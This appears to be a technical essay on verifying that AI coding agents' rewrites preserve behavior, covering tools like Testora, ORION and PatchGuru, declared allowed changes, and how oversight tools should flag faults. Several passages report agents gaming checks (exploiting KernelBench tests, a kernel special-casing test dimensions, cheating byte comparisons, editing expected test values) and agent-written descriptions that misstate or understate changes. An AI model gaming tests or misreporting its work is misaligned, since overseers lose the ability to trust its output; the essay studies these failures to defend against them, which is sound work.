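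The risk grows if developers use the judge's verdicts to train coding agents, which Ugare and Chandra propose as a way to avoid running tests. An agent could learn to write the kinds of faults that the judge misses, much as models learned to exploit KernelBench's tests. The judge's measured accuracy would then no longer apply, because the faults would differ from those in the study.

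## How is an intended change told apart from an accidental one?

A difference in behavior between two versions may be what the developer asked for rather than a fault. Coding agents often refactor while they fix a bug or add a feature. Some outputs should then differ and the rest should not, so judging a difference requires knowing the purpose of the change.

### How often agents mix refactoring with other work

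A later version of *Agentic Refactoring* reports that 36.6% of 51,412 refactorings by coding agents were in mixed commits, which are saved sets of changes whose messages did not mention refactoring. This is a better figure to use than the first version's 53.9%, which came from 8,324 of 15,451 refactorings. For the first version, the researchers ran RefactoringMiner, a program that recognizes 103 kinds of refactoring, on 14,998 agent commits in Java projects.

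Both figures are rough because the researchers classified commits by searching their messages for keywords. The keywords include "fix", "add" and "change", so a message such as "Fix login error" counts as announcing a refactoring even if the commit mixes refactoring with other changes. A pure refactoring with a vague message counts as mixed.

Human developers also mix refactoring with other changes. *Refactoring Runaway* (2026) compared patches that resolve reported issues and found that human developers refactored more often than agents did. Among the agent frameworks it studied, OpenHands refactored least often, in 14.68% of its patches.

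### Testora: comparing each difference with the stated purpose

Testora, the tool that DiffTestGen later built on, uses the text that accompanies a pull request to decide whether a difference is a fault. Pradel (2025), in *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle*, describes three steps:

1. **Generate tests.** A language model reads the code changes and writes up to 40 short programs that might behave differently on the two versions. Half cover normal use and half cover unusual cases.
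2. **Run both versions.** Testora compares everything the programs print, including errors. It repeats each test that shows a difference, to discard random variation, and then shortens the test.
3. **Classify the difference.** A model reads the title, description, commit messages and discussion of the pull request, along with the documentation of the functions involved. It then answers five questions: whether the difference is noteworthy, whether it is random, whether the test uses only public functions, whether the inputs are valid, and whether the difference matches the developer's intent.

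Testora reports a difference only if all five answers point to an unintended change.

One regression Testora found was in SciPy. A pull request added support for more types of array to a function that estimates entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of values is. For one list of 14 integers, the result rose from 2.3588 to 2.5285. The pull request's description gave no reason for the result to change, so Testora reported the difference. The developers had already merged the change, and they later confirmed the fault and fixed it.

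Across hundreds of pull requests to four Python projects, Testora found 19 regressions and 11 accidental bug fixes. One of the accidental fixes was a change to the marshmallow library that was described as a "minor refactor" but corrected the output of a utility function. Pradel reported the 13 regressions that were still present, and developers confirmed 10 of them.

To measure the classifier separately, Pradel labeled 164 differences by hand, of which 25 were unintended. The classifier flagged about 26 differences, including 15 of the 25 unintended ones, for a precision of 58% and a recall of 60%. Asking only whether the difference was intended flagged about 95, including about 23 of the 25. The five questions therefore remove most of the false alarms but miss more of the unintended differences. These results used GPT-4o-mini, which newer models have long surpassed.

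Testora has no numerical tolerance, so it compares printed text exactly and relies on the model to dismiss small differences. In another SciPy change, meant to improve precision, a result changed in its seventeenth digit. The model correctly classified the difference as intended, but partly because the new number had fewer decimal places, which is not evidence of accuracy. A tolerance derived from rounding analysis would handle such cases without a model, and the model would judge only the larger differences.

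### Meta's tests for risky changes

Meta uses a related method on its systems, which contain hundreds of millions of lines of code. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a catching test as one that passes on the old version and fails on the new one. Because it fails on the new version, such a test can't join the permanent test suite with the change. Its only use is to reveal a possible fault before the change is merged.

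In Meta's more successful method, a model infers the purpose of a change from its title, summary and code, then lists mistakes a programmer might make while carrying it out. For example, if the change adds a discount to an invoice, the code might apply the discount twice. The system puts that mistake into a copy of the old version, creating a mutant, and writes a test that passes on the old version and fails on the mutant. It then runs the test on the real change, where a failure may reveal a similar mistake.

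Becker and colleagues compared this with simpler methods, generating 22,126 tests in total:

| How the system produced the tests | Tests | Passed before the change and failed after it |
|---|---|---|
| From inferred purpose and risks | 811 | 6.4% |
| By treating the change itself as a mutant | 1,621 | 2.5% |
| From the old version, without seeing the change | 6,693 | 1.6% |
| By chance, while writing other tests | 13,001 | 0.2% |

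Most of these failures still come from intended changes or badly written tests. Becker and colleagues filtered them with fixed rules and several language models as judges, which reduced the number people had to review by about 70%. They believe the filter discarded no real faults, but they did not measure how many it missed.

After this review, Meta's team sent messages to 41 engineers asking whether a change in behavior was intended. Eight of the messages (19.5%) revealed real faults, four of which would have caused serious failures in production. The share of serious faults is high partly because the system tests only changes that another model has rated as high risk.

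A rate of one real fault in five messages is acceptable if each message is quick to answer. Engineers needed at most a few minutes, because the message described the change in behavior and they didn't have to read a test. In one example, an expression "used to evaluate to true, but now evaluates to false; is that expected?" A reordered list inside a large data structure takes much longer to assess, so Becker and colleagues rank simple differences higher.

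Knowing the purpose of a change helps most when it is only a refactoring. Meta's rules treat any specific change in behavior as suspicious when the purpose is to refactor or to remove unused code.

### Writing down what should change and what should not

Comparing two versions can't reveal a fix that does nothing, because their outputs are the same. The check also needs to know what the new output should be. For the inputs that the change is meant to affect, we can replace the reference output in the acceptance criterion:

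d(E(x), P′(x)) ≤ τ(x)

E(x) is the intended output, which often depends on the old output, P(x). For inputs where the function should now return one more than before, E(x) = P(x) + 1. For inputs where no change is intended, E(x) = P(x), which gives the original criterion.

*PatchGuru* (Le-Cong, Le and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that writes such conditions automatically. A language model reads a pull request and any linked issue, then turns the intent into executable checks of what should stay the same, what should change and what is new. In one case, a change to marshmallow was meant to let its URL checker accept file URLs. The new version accepted URLs starting with "file://" but still rejected those starting with "FILE://". Both versions rejected "FILE://", so comparing them on that input showed no difference, but the new version failed PatchGuru's check.

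On 400 pull requests, PatchGuru gave 39 warnings, 24 of them correct. Testora gave 22 warnings on the same requests, seven of them correct, but it found five problems that PatchGuru missed. Eight of PatchGuru's 15 false warnings came from unrealistic inputs, so it also needs a clear input domain.

#### ORION's lists

*Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes ORION, which makes two lists for each important changed function, one of behavior to preserve and one of behavior to change. ORION generates tests for both lists, runs them on both versions of the code, and classifies the differences using fixed rules and a language model.

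The list of behavior to preserve makes the system test things that the change was not about. A pull request to yt-dlp, a video downloader, was meant to handle broken video links in Patreon posts, but its new check also rejected working links. Tests written only for the stated purpose would cover only broken links and would pass. ORION's first list included the requirement that posts with working links still download, and the resulting test exposed the fault.

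Fu and colleagues tested ORION on 154 pull requests, half of which had introduced a regression according to the projects' developers. They compared the tools by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. The counts below follow from their reported precision and recall, and the last row is calculated for comparison.

| Tool | Faulty requests flagged (of 77) | Harmless requests flagged (of 77) | F1 |
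|---|---|---|---|
| ORION, with DeepSeek | 49 | 34 | 0.61 |
| Claude Code, with Claude Sonnet 5 | 32 | 13 | 0.52 |
| Testora, with DeepSeek | 18 | 16 | 0.32 |
| Codex | 14 | 10 | 0.28 |
| Flagging every request | 77 | 77 | 0.67 |

ORION has the highest F1 of the four tools, but a tool that flagged everything would score higher. F1 doesn't count correctly accepted requests, so on a balanced set it favors tools that flag a lot. Claude Code classified 96 of the 154 requests correctly, and ORION classified 92. Some of ORION's 49 correct flags were also lucky, because only 38 came with evidence related to the regression that developers had reported.

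If only 5% of pull requests introduced a regression and ORION's error rates stayed the same, about 7% of its flags would be right.

ORION did much better on recent pull requests. It gave 28 warnings across 1,459 requests merged into four Python projects. Nine of these warnings no longer applied to the current code. The other 19 included nine likely bugs, eight of which maintainers have confirmed. ORION flagged 2% of these requests but 44% of the harmless ones in the benchmark, so the benchmark rates don't carry over. The field study shows that the tool can find real bugs that reviewers missed, but not how many others it overlooked.

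The lists seem to help more with finding differences than with judging them. When Fu and colleagues generated tests directly from the code changes, recall fell from 64% to 26%. When they kept the tests but removed the lists and the stated intent from the final judgment, F1 fell only from 0.61 to 0.60, less than the usual variation between runs.

### When the agent writes its own description

All these tools depend on a description of the change, which a coding agent may have written after making the change. Suppose an agent accidentally deletes a check that rejects negative quantities, then reads its own edit and describes it as "simplifies input validation". A tool that compares behavior with that description may classify the lost check as intended. Code comments had a similar effect in Heumann's game project.

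Few pull request descriptions are obviously wrong. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 pull requests by five agents and found a clear mismatch between description and code in 1.7% of all pull requests and 3.5% of refactorings. Across all tasks, the most common problem was a description that claimed changes the agent hadn't made. For refactorings, it was a description that understated the scope of the change, which accounted for 40.5% of the mismatches. Understated scope is a particular problem here because the reviewer doesn't learn that other behavior might have changed.

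*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also found that agents' descriptions generally match their edits. But neither result shows that the descriptions are reliable about behavior. Gong and colleagues scored each description by its length relative to the size of the change, the types of file it mentioned and the kind of task, so their score can't detect a false statement about what the program now does. A close match between description and code can even mislead, because an agent that describes its finished edit will describe its mistakes too.

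Descriptions written by people can be wrong too. In seven of PatchGuru's 24 correct warnings, the code behaved well and the description was inaccurate. An issue that someone wrote before the agent started is a better source, since it can't have been adapted to the result. In the marshmallow example, the requirement to accept file addresses without a host name appeared only in the linked issue.

### Declaring the allowed changes before the edit

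A more reliable approach is to agree on the allowed changes before the agent edits anything. Suppose an online shop should charge $5 for delivery on orders under $50, but its code also charges for orders of exactly $50. A developer asks an agent to fix this and to split the invoice code into smaller functions. The declaration could be:

| Output | Inputs affected | Allowed change |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery charge | Orders of exactly $50 | From $5 to $0 |
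| Invoice total | Orders of exactly $50 | $5 lower |
| Average parcel weight in the monthly report | All months | Relative difference up to 10⁻¹², because the order of addition may change |
| Everything else | All | None |

An ordinary program can check this without judging anyone's intent. If an order of exactly $50 costs the same as before, the fix has failed. If an order of $45 becomes cheaper, the fix is too broad. The parcel weight has a tolerance but the invoice total doesn't, so the check won't accept a wrong total as a rounding difference.

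A list of intended changes is useful only if it is specific. An agent could write "invoice totals may change", which would permit almost any error in them, so the developer should write or approve the list. Reading a short list takes much less time than reviewing a large edit.

Separating the two tasks makes the check even simpler. The agent splits the code into functions in the first commit, where only the rounding difference is allowed, and fixes the delivery charge in the second. Any other difference in behavior in the first commit then needs an explanation, regardless of the commit message. *Agentic Refactoring* also recommends putting cleanup in separate commits.

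The main objection is that developers can't always predict what has to change. Le-Cong and colleagues note that people usually write full specifications of a change by hand and that it is hard to cover every relevant input. A declaration is easier to write for a refactoring, because most of it is "no change". But an agent may discover halfway through that the fix also affects refunds.

In that case the agent should stop and ask to amend the declaration, and the developer should keep the original declaration. Otherwise the agent could run the comparison, see that refunds have changed, and add refunds to the declaration.

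The tools described here all infer the intent after the edit, so their results don't show how many faults would be caught by declaring the intent beforehand. ORION's results suggest that an explicit list helps find differences even when a model guessed its contents. A list the developer approved should be more accurate, but it will still miss any behavior that the developer didn't consider and the tests don't cover.

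A strict declaration will also reject some improvements. The "minor refactor" in marshmallow would have failed, although its new output was correct. The developer could then accept the correction as a separate change.

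## What should an oversight tool flag?

A tool that oversees coding agents has to summarize the results of many checks in a short message for a person. Researchers have measured most of these checks separately, but nobody has tested a tool that combines them, so any design depends partly on judgment. A reasonable design has four verdicts, a list of changes to flag, and a rule for when a flag justifies interrupting someone.

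### Four verdicts instead of pass or fail

A pass can mean that a proof covers every input, or only that three tests happened to agree. Four verdicts keep these cases apart:

| Verdict | What the tool needs before returning it |
|---|---|
| Proved on a stated domain | A proof that the outputs differ by at most τ for every input in that domain |
| No difference found within a justified tolerance | Runs on stated inputs, and a reason for the value of τ |
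| Inconclusive | A check that could not run, conflicting evidence, or changed code that no input reached |
| Different | An input in the domain on which the two versions break the acceptance criterion |

An oversight tool should report each verdict with the inputs it tested, what it compared and what it assumed. For a rewritten invoice module, it might report that it replayed 3,000 randomly chosen November orders, compared totals, emails and database rows, and used a stand-in for the payment service. A reader can then see that the verdict doesn't cover the year-end job.

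Kachroo and colleagues already use an "unclear" verdict, and numoracle and equiv also sometimes give no answer. No study has tested how reviewers respond when a tool also separates proofs from clean test runs.

A "different" result isn't always an error, because the developer may have declared the change in advance. An "inconclusive" result should never count as a pass. A team should track how often inconclusive results appear, since a tool that returns them for 40% of changes isn't checking much.

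### One rewrite through every check

Suppose a program computes the variance of a list of message arrival times. The reference version goes through the list twice, first to find the mean m and then to average the squared distances from it. An agent replaces this with a single pass that averages the squares and subtracts m². Zhang and colleagues found the same formula in a GPU kernel. In exact arithmetic, the two are equal:

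(1/n) Σ(xᵢ − m)² = (1/n) Σxᵢ² − 2m · (1/n) Σxᵢ + m² = (1/n) Σxᵢ² − m²

For the numbers 4, 7, 13 and 16, the mean is 10. The reference computes (36 + 9 + 9 + 36)/4 = 22.5, and the candidate computes 490/4 − 100 = 22.5.

Adding the same amount to every number doesn't change how spread out they are, so the variance should stay at 22.5. In double precision, adding the numbers from left to right, the versions return:

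| Added to each number | Reference | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| 10⁷ | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| 10⁸ | 22.5 | 22 |
| 10⁹ | 22.5 | −128 |

A variance can't be negative. The candidate fails because neighboring double-precision numbers near 10¹⁸ are 128 apart. The mean of the squares should be 10¹⁸ + 2 × 10¹⁰ + 122.5, and the squared mean should be 10¹⁸ + 2 × 10¹⁰ + 100. Rounding turns the 122.5 into 0 and the 100 into 128, which leaves −128. The reference subtracts the mean before squaring, so it squares only −6, −3, 3 and 6.

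Numbers this large are common in practice. Unix timestamps, which count the seconds since 1970, are now about 1.8 × 10⁹.

| Check | What it reports |
|---|---|
| Comparing the compiled code | The code differs, which settles nothing |
| Running both versions on 4, 7, 13, 16 | An exact match |
| Measuring test coverage | That single test runs every changed line |
| Random lists of four numbers between 0 and 1 | Differences below 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
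| Proof over the real numbers | The formulas are equal |
| Proof over floating-point values | No proof, as with a harmless reordering |
| Running both versions on the list shifted by 10⁹ | 22.5 against −128 |
| Reversing the shifted list | The candidate's answer changes from −128 to 0, and the reference's stays at 22.5 |
| Running both in 128-bit arithmetic | Both give 22.5, so rounding caused the difference |
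| Stochastic rounding on the shifted list | The candidate returns −128, 0, 128 or 256 |

A language model judge might recognize the algebra and accept the change, or recognize the cancellation and reject it. The accuracy figures from Ugare and Chandra, which come from repository patches, don't show which is more likely. A judge would help most by supplying the shifted list, because the tool can then run the code on it.

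A tool that used the sum of the two versions' rounding bounds as its tolerance would accept −128. When four positive numbers lie close together compared with their mean, each square is rounded at most four times in computing the average, and the squared mean goes through seven roundings. The candidate's error is therefore at most about 11u·m², which is about 1,220 for the shifted list. The reference's error is at most about 10⁻¹³. The versions differ by 150.5, well within the sum of the two bounds.

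The sum of the bounds shows only that rounding can explain the difference. The tolerance also needs a reason that doesn't depend on the candidate's own formula, such as the reference's accuracy or what users of the result need. If the variance must be accurate to within 1%, τ is 0.225 for this list, and the candidate's error bound is more than 5,000 times τ.

The tool can still return "proved" on a smaller domain. For four positive numbers whose mean is at most 900 times their standard deviation, the same analysis shows that the relative error stays below 10⁻⁹, and the algebra rules out any other difference. The tool would report "proved" for that domain and "different" for timestamps, with the shifted list attached. The agent can keep the single pass by first subtracting the first number from every number in the list. The list becomes 0, 3, 9 and 12, and the formula gives 58.5 − 36 = 22.5.

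### What to flag whatever the size of the difference

Some changes deserve a flag even if every number still matches. The evidence for them varies:

| Change | Why flag it |
|---|---|
| Different handling of errors, NaN or infinity | Patel and colleagues linked changed error handling to failures in later work, and it was the most common exact failure in Shah and Shrestha's audit |
| Output that newly varies between runs | The variation can be a race between threads, and it makes every other comparison less reliable |
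| Different side effects or permissions | No numerical distance applies to a deleted file; this is mainly a matter of judgment |
| A removed check with no counterpart | In assay's sessions, agents reviewing a large rewrite usually failed to restore one |
| Edits to tests, tolerances or the reference | They change what a pass means |
| Changed code that no test reached | A run can't reveal a difference in code that it never executes |

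In the variance example, a numerical fault can also change error handling. If the next line takes the square root to get the standard deviation, Python's math.sqrt() raises an exception on −128, while NumPy's version returns NaN. A test that compares only ordinary numbers could miss this case.

Most of these flags require a comparison with the old program. If the old program's output also varied between runs, the variation isn't new. If callers already reject NaN, how the new code handles it is outside the input domain. To check permissions, the tool can record which files, network addresses and accounts each version uses, and compare the lists exactly. A rewrite can make a private file readable by every user by changing a single setting, without changing the file's contents.

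To look for lost checks, the tool can list every condition in the old code that rejects an input or raises an error, then find or generate an input that triggers each one. If the new version accepts that input, the check is gone, no matter where the agent moved the surrounding code. If the tool can't find an input that triggers a condition, it keeps that condition on the list and marks it inconclusive.

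Edits to tests need more care, because a legitimate refactoring often requires them. For example, renaming a public function breaks every test that calls it. The tool can run the original tests through a small adapter that translates the old name to the new one, so a rename is no reason to change a test's expected value.

An oversight tool shouldn't clear its flag for untested code just because a change adds tests. Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) examined 86,156 changes to test files in coding agents' pull requests in *All Smoke, No Alarm*. They warn that a test file without explicit assertions runs code without verifying what it does, so counting test files overstates how much a project checks. A better measure is to plant a few mutants (small deliberate bugs) in the changed lines and see whether the tests fail.

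### What to flag by degree

Other differences matter only when they are relatively large, so the tool should first report how much of the error bound each one uses. Higham and Mary's experiments suggest that correct programs seldom come near even a probabilistic bound, so a difference that uses 80% of one is worth checking although it passes. No study has established the best cutoff. A team can choose one by making harmless changes to the reference, such as reordering its sums, and recording how much of the bound the resulting differences use.

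The tool should also flag a large increase in the error bound, because the share of the bound that a rewrite uses can then be misleading. On the shifted list, the variance rewrite uses only 12% of its bound, but that bound is about 10¹⁶ times the reference's.

An oversight tool should report the total difference from a frozen baseline separately from the change made by each edit, because drift builds up over edits that each look harmless. If the developers allow a total change of 0.1% and the result has already moved by 0.08%, the tool should alert someone before the next agent starts that little of the tolerance is left.

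When a code change alters decisions near a cutoff, the tool should list each changed decision and its distance from the cutoff. If many of them are very close, the tool should send the flag to whoever set the cutoff.

The size of the edit is a weaker signal. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* suggests reviewing agents' pull requests more closely when they delete a lot of code or touch many files, but notes that more work is needed to link these features to later problems.

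### How well do people and models review large changes?

A flag that only prompts someone to read a large diff carefully is unlikely to help much. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) studied 330,343 pull requests that each changed several files. Each additional file reduced a given file's odds of receiving a review comment by about 8.7%, so ten more files would reduce them by about 60%. They also cite an experiment in which 106 participants were 64% more likely to find a bug in the first file than one in the last.

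Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, because reviewers can read a file without commenting. More comments also did not mean fewer later bug fixes. The rate of later bugs was lowest for pull requests that changed about ten files, and higher for very small and very large ones. This supports splitting up a huge refactoring, but not into the smallest possible pieces.

Reviewers also have more to read. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) cites data from more than 10,000 developers showing that review time per pull request rose 91% in teams that used AI heavily. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 25% of human-written pull requests were reviewed only by people, compared with 8% of agent-written ones in the same repositories. People took part in both kinds about as often overall, but on agent-written ones, more of their comments instructed the agent instead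 of reviewing the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found more code and fewer human review comments per line in leading open-source AI projects.

Models that review code have similar trouble with large changes. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,000 open-source pull requests, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. Claude Opus 5 identified 71.9% of the bugs in its first five comments. Across models, the chance of finding the bug was lower in larger diffs and in diffs that mixed several kinds of file. Bugs visible in the diff itself had 2.6 times the odds of detection of other bugs.

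Only about 8% of the models' steps involved running the code. The models opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%, so finding the right file was seldom the main problem. An oversight tool can run both versions on an input where they behave differently, which these reviews mostly did not do.

#### Tools that recognize refactorings

A tool can also shorten the diff. When an agent moves a function to another file, an ordinary diff shows the whole function as deleted in one place and added in another. *RAID* (Brito and Valente, 2021) describes a browser extension that recognizes the move and shows only the lines that changed. Eight professional developers used it for three months. The median number of lines to review fell from 14.5 to 2 for moved code, and from 113 to 55 when part of a function became a new function. The study didn't measure whether the developers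 found more faults.

*Understanding Code Change with Micro-Changes* (2024) mentions a related tool, RefDistiller, that looks for missing or extra edits in manual refactorings. This is closer to what oversight needs, because a lost check is the result of an extra edit that deleted a line that should have stayed.

Recognized refactorings explain only part of a typical rewrite. In *How Much Can a Behavior-Preserving Changeset Be Decomposed into Refactoring Operations?*, Someya, Chen and colleagues (2025) took 100 pairs of equivalent Java methods and tried to turn one method in each pair into the other using operations that a standard detector recognizes. These operations accounted for 33.9% of the differences, even after the researchers matched the names by hand. Adding 67 more operations, such as reversing a condition and swapping its branches, raised the share to 77.5%. The methods came from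 different projects, so real edits may be easier to explain.

The tool could therefore collapse the edits it recognizes and show the rest first. It still has to run the collapsed code, because a moved function may behave differently in its new place.

### When is a flag worth a person's time?

The basic rule is to interrupt a person if the probability of a fault times its cost exceeds the cost of the review. Reviewers also miss faults, so the rule becomes

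p × q × C > r

where p is the probability that the flagged change is faulty, q is the chance that the reviewer then finds the fault, C is the cost if it reaches users, and r is the cost of the review.

For r, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, provide a starting point. Developers at Tencent spent 10 to 20 minutes on each alarm from a tool that searches code for bugs. Fifteen minutes at $100 an hour costs $25. For q, half is a rough guess. While building their benchmark, Yang and colleagues found about as many bugs that reviewers had caught before merging as bugs that surfaced later. With these values, p has to exceed $50/C:

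| Cost of the fault | Interrupt if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| $100, such as a typo in a report | 50% |
| $5,000, such as a day of wrong invoices | 1% |
| $500,000, such as corrupted customer records | 0.01% |

The dollar amounts are illustrative, but the thresholds differ so much that one cutoff for every flag would make little sense. The same suspicious difference might justify interrupting someone if it appears in billing code, but only a line in a weekly summary if it appears in code that produces an internal report.

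The probability p depends on how common faults are. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested six model reviewers on short functions. With its fullest prompt, 12.1% of rejections would be of correct code if 30% of the functions were faulty, and 34.7% if 10% were. At the same error rates, about 74% of rejections would be of correct code if 2% of the functions were faulty. About one rejection in four would then be right, but for a $5,000 fault, the $25 review would still save about $640 on average.

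#### The cost of false alarms

The rule applies to each flag separately, but false alarms affect how people respond to the next one. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes evidence that frequent false alarms make operators slower and less likely to respond. If false alarms reduced q from 0.5 to 0.1, the threshold for a $5,000 fault would rise from 1% to 5%.

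*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* reports that in one week in 2009, Google engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings from FindBugs, a program that looks for bugs in Java code. They filed bug reports for 44% of these warnings but fixed only 16%. When the warnings later appeared as comments in code review, false alarms made developers lose confidence in the tool.

Google then required that fewer than 10% of the warnings from a check shown in code review be "effective false positives", meaning that the developer saw the warning and took no useful action. Checks that stop the program from compiling must produce none. If developers call a check unhelpful in more than 10% of their responses to it, the team disables it until its author improves it.

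To reconcile a 10% limit on false alarms with a rule that would interrupt someone over a 1% risk, the tool should check alarms automatically before showing them to a person. At Tencent, 328 of 433 alarms were false, and combining a language model with static analysis removed 94–98% of the false ones for at most 12 cents per alarm. If it removed 95%, about 16 false alarms would remain alongside at most 105 real ones. Running both versions of the code on the suspicious input, as Kachroo and colleagues did, is another way to filter out false alarms. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* found that 28 of 167 wrong rejections became acceptances when the model reviewed the same program again, so even repeating the review with the same model removes some false alarms.

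Some flags will still point to problems that are unlikely but could do serious harm. More false alarms are acceptable for these flags if a reviewer can dismiss each one quickly, as with Meta's catching tests. For example, a reviewer can quickly answer "orders of exactly $50 now cost $5 less; did you intend this?" but can't quickly inspect 40 files.

### Why the agent should not control its own check

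An agent that has to make a check pass can correct the code or weaken the check. It may weaken the check without intending to deceive. For example, an agent that treats its new variance formula as correct may change the expected value in a failing test as part of its task. In Heumann's game project, agents did try to cheat the byte-for-byte comparison.

The developers should therefore keep the reference, the original tests, the tolerances and the comparison program where the agent can't change them, and run the check in a separate environment. The agent can propose new inputs, which add evidence, but it shouldn't be able to remove existing ones. Some inputs should also stay hidden from the agent, or it could write a special case for each failure it sees, like the one in the fake ReLU kernel that detected the test's dimensions.

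The tool should report how many attempts an agent made before a version passed, and test that final version on fresh inputs, because repeated attempts make it more likely that a faulty version will pass. If a check misses 5% of faulty versions and an agent submits 20 of them, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, assuming the attempts are independent. Real attempts resemble each other, so this figure is only a guide.

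The check also needs testing. Shah and Shrestha keep 19 deliberately broken kernels and require their verifier to reject all of them and accept the correct reference. Running a set like this after every change to the tool would reveal whether a person or an agent had disabled part of it.

A second model cannot fully replace this separation. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) asks what independent evidence remains if one model writes a change and another approves it. Different models tend to make the same mistakes, so the second model may add very little independent evidence unless it supplies a counterexample or a checked proof.

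The agent's account of the change isn't enough either, because the agent can be mistaken about what it did. In one of Yang and colleagues' tasks, from the browser automation project Selenium, a code comment and the pull request's description both stated the intended behavior, but the code didn't implement it, and every model endorsed the faulty condition. People can also accept changes that are poorly described. Gong and colleagues found that developers accepted 43% of agents' refactorings whose descriptions clearly didn't match the code, compared with 78% of the others.

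The agent's account is still useful as a list of claims to test. If the agent reports that it removed a duplicate check, the tool can run the inputs that the old check rejected. If the agent calls the variance rewrite a simplification that doesn't change behavior, the tool should show the developer that claim next to the two results, 22.5 and −128.
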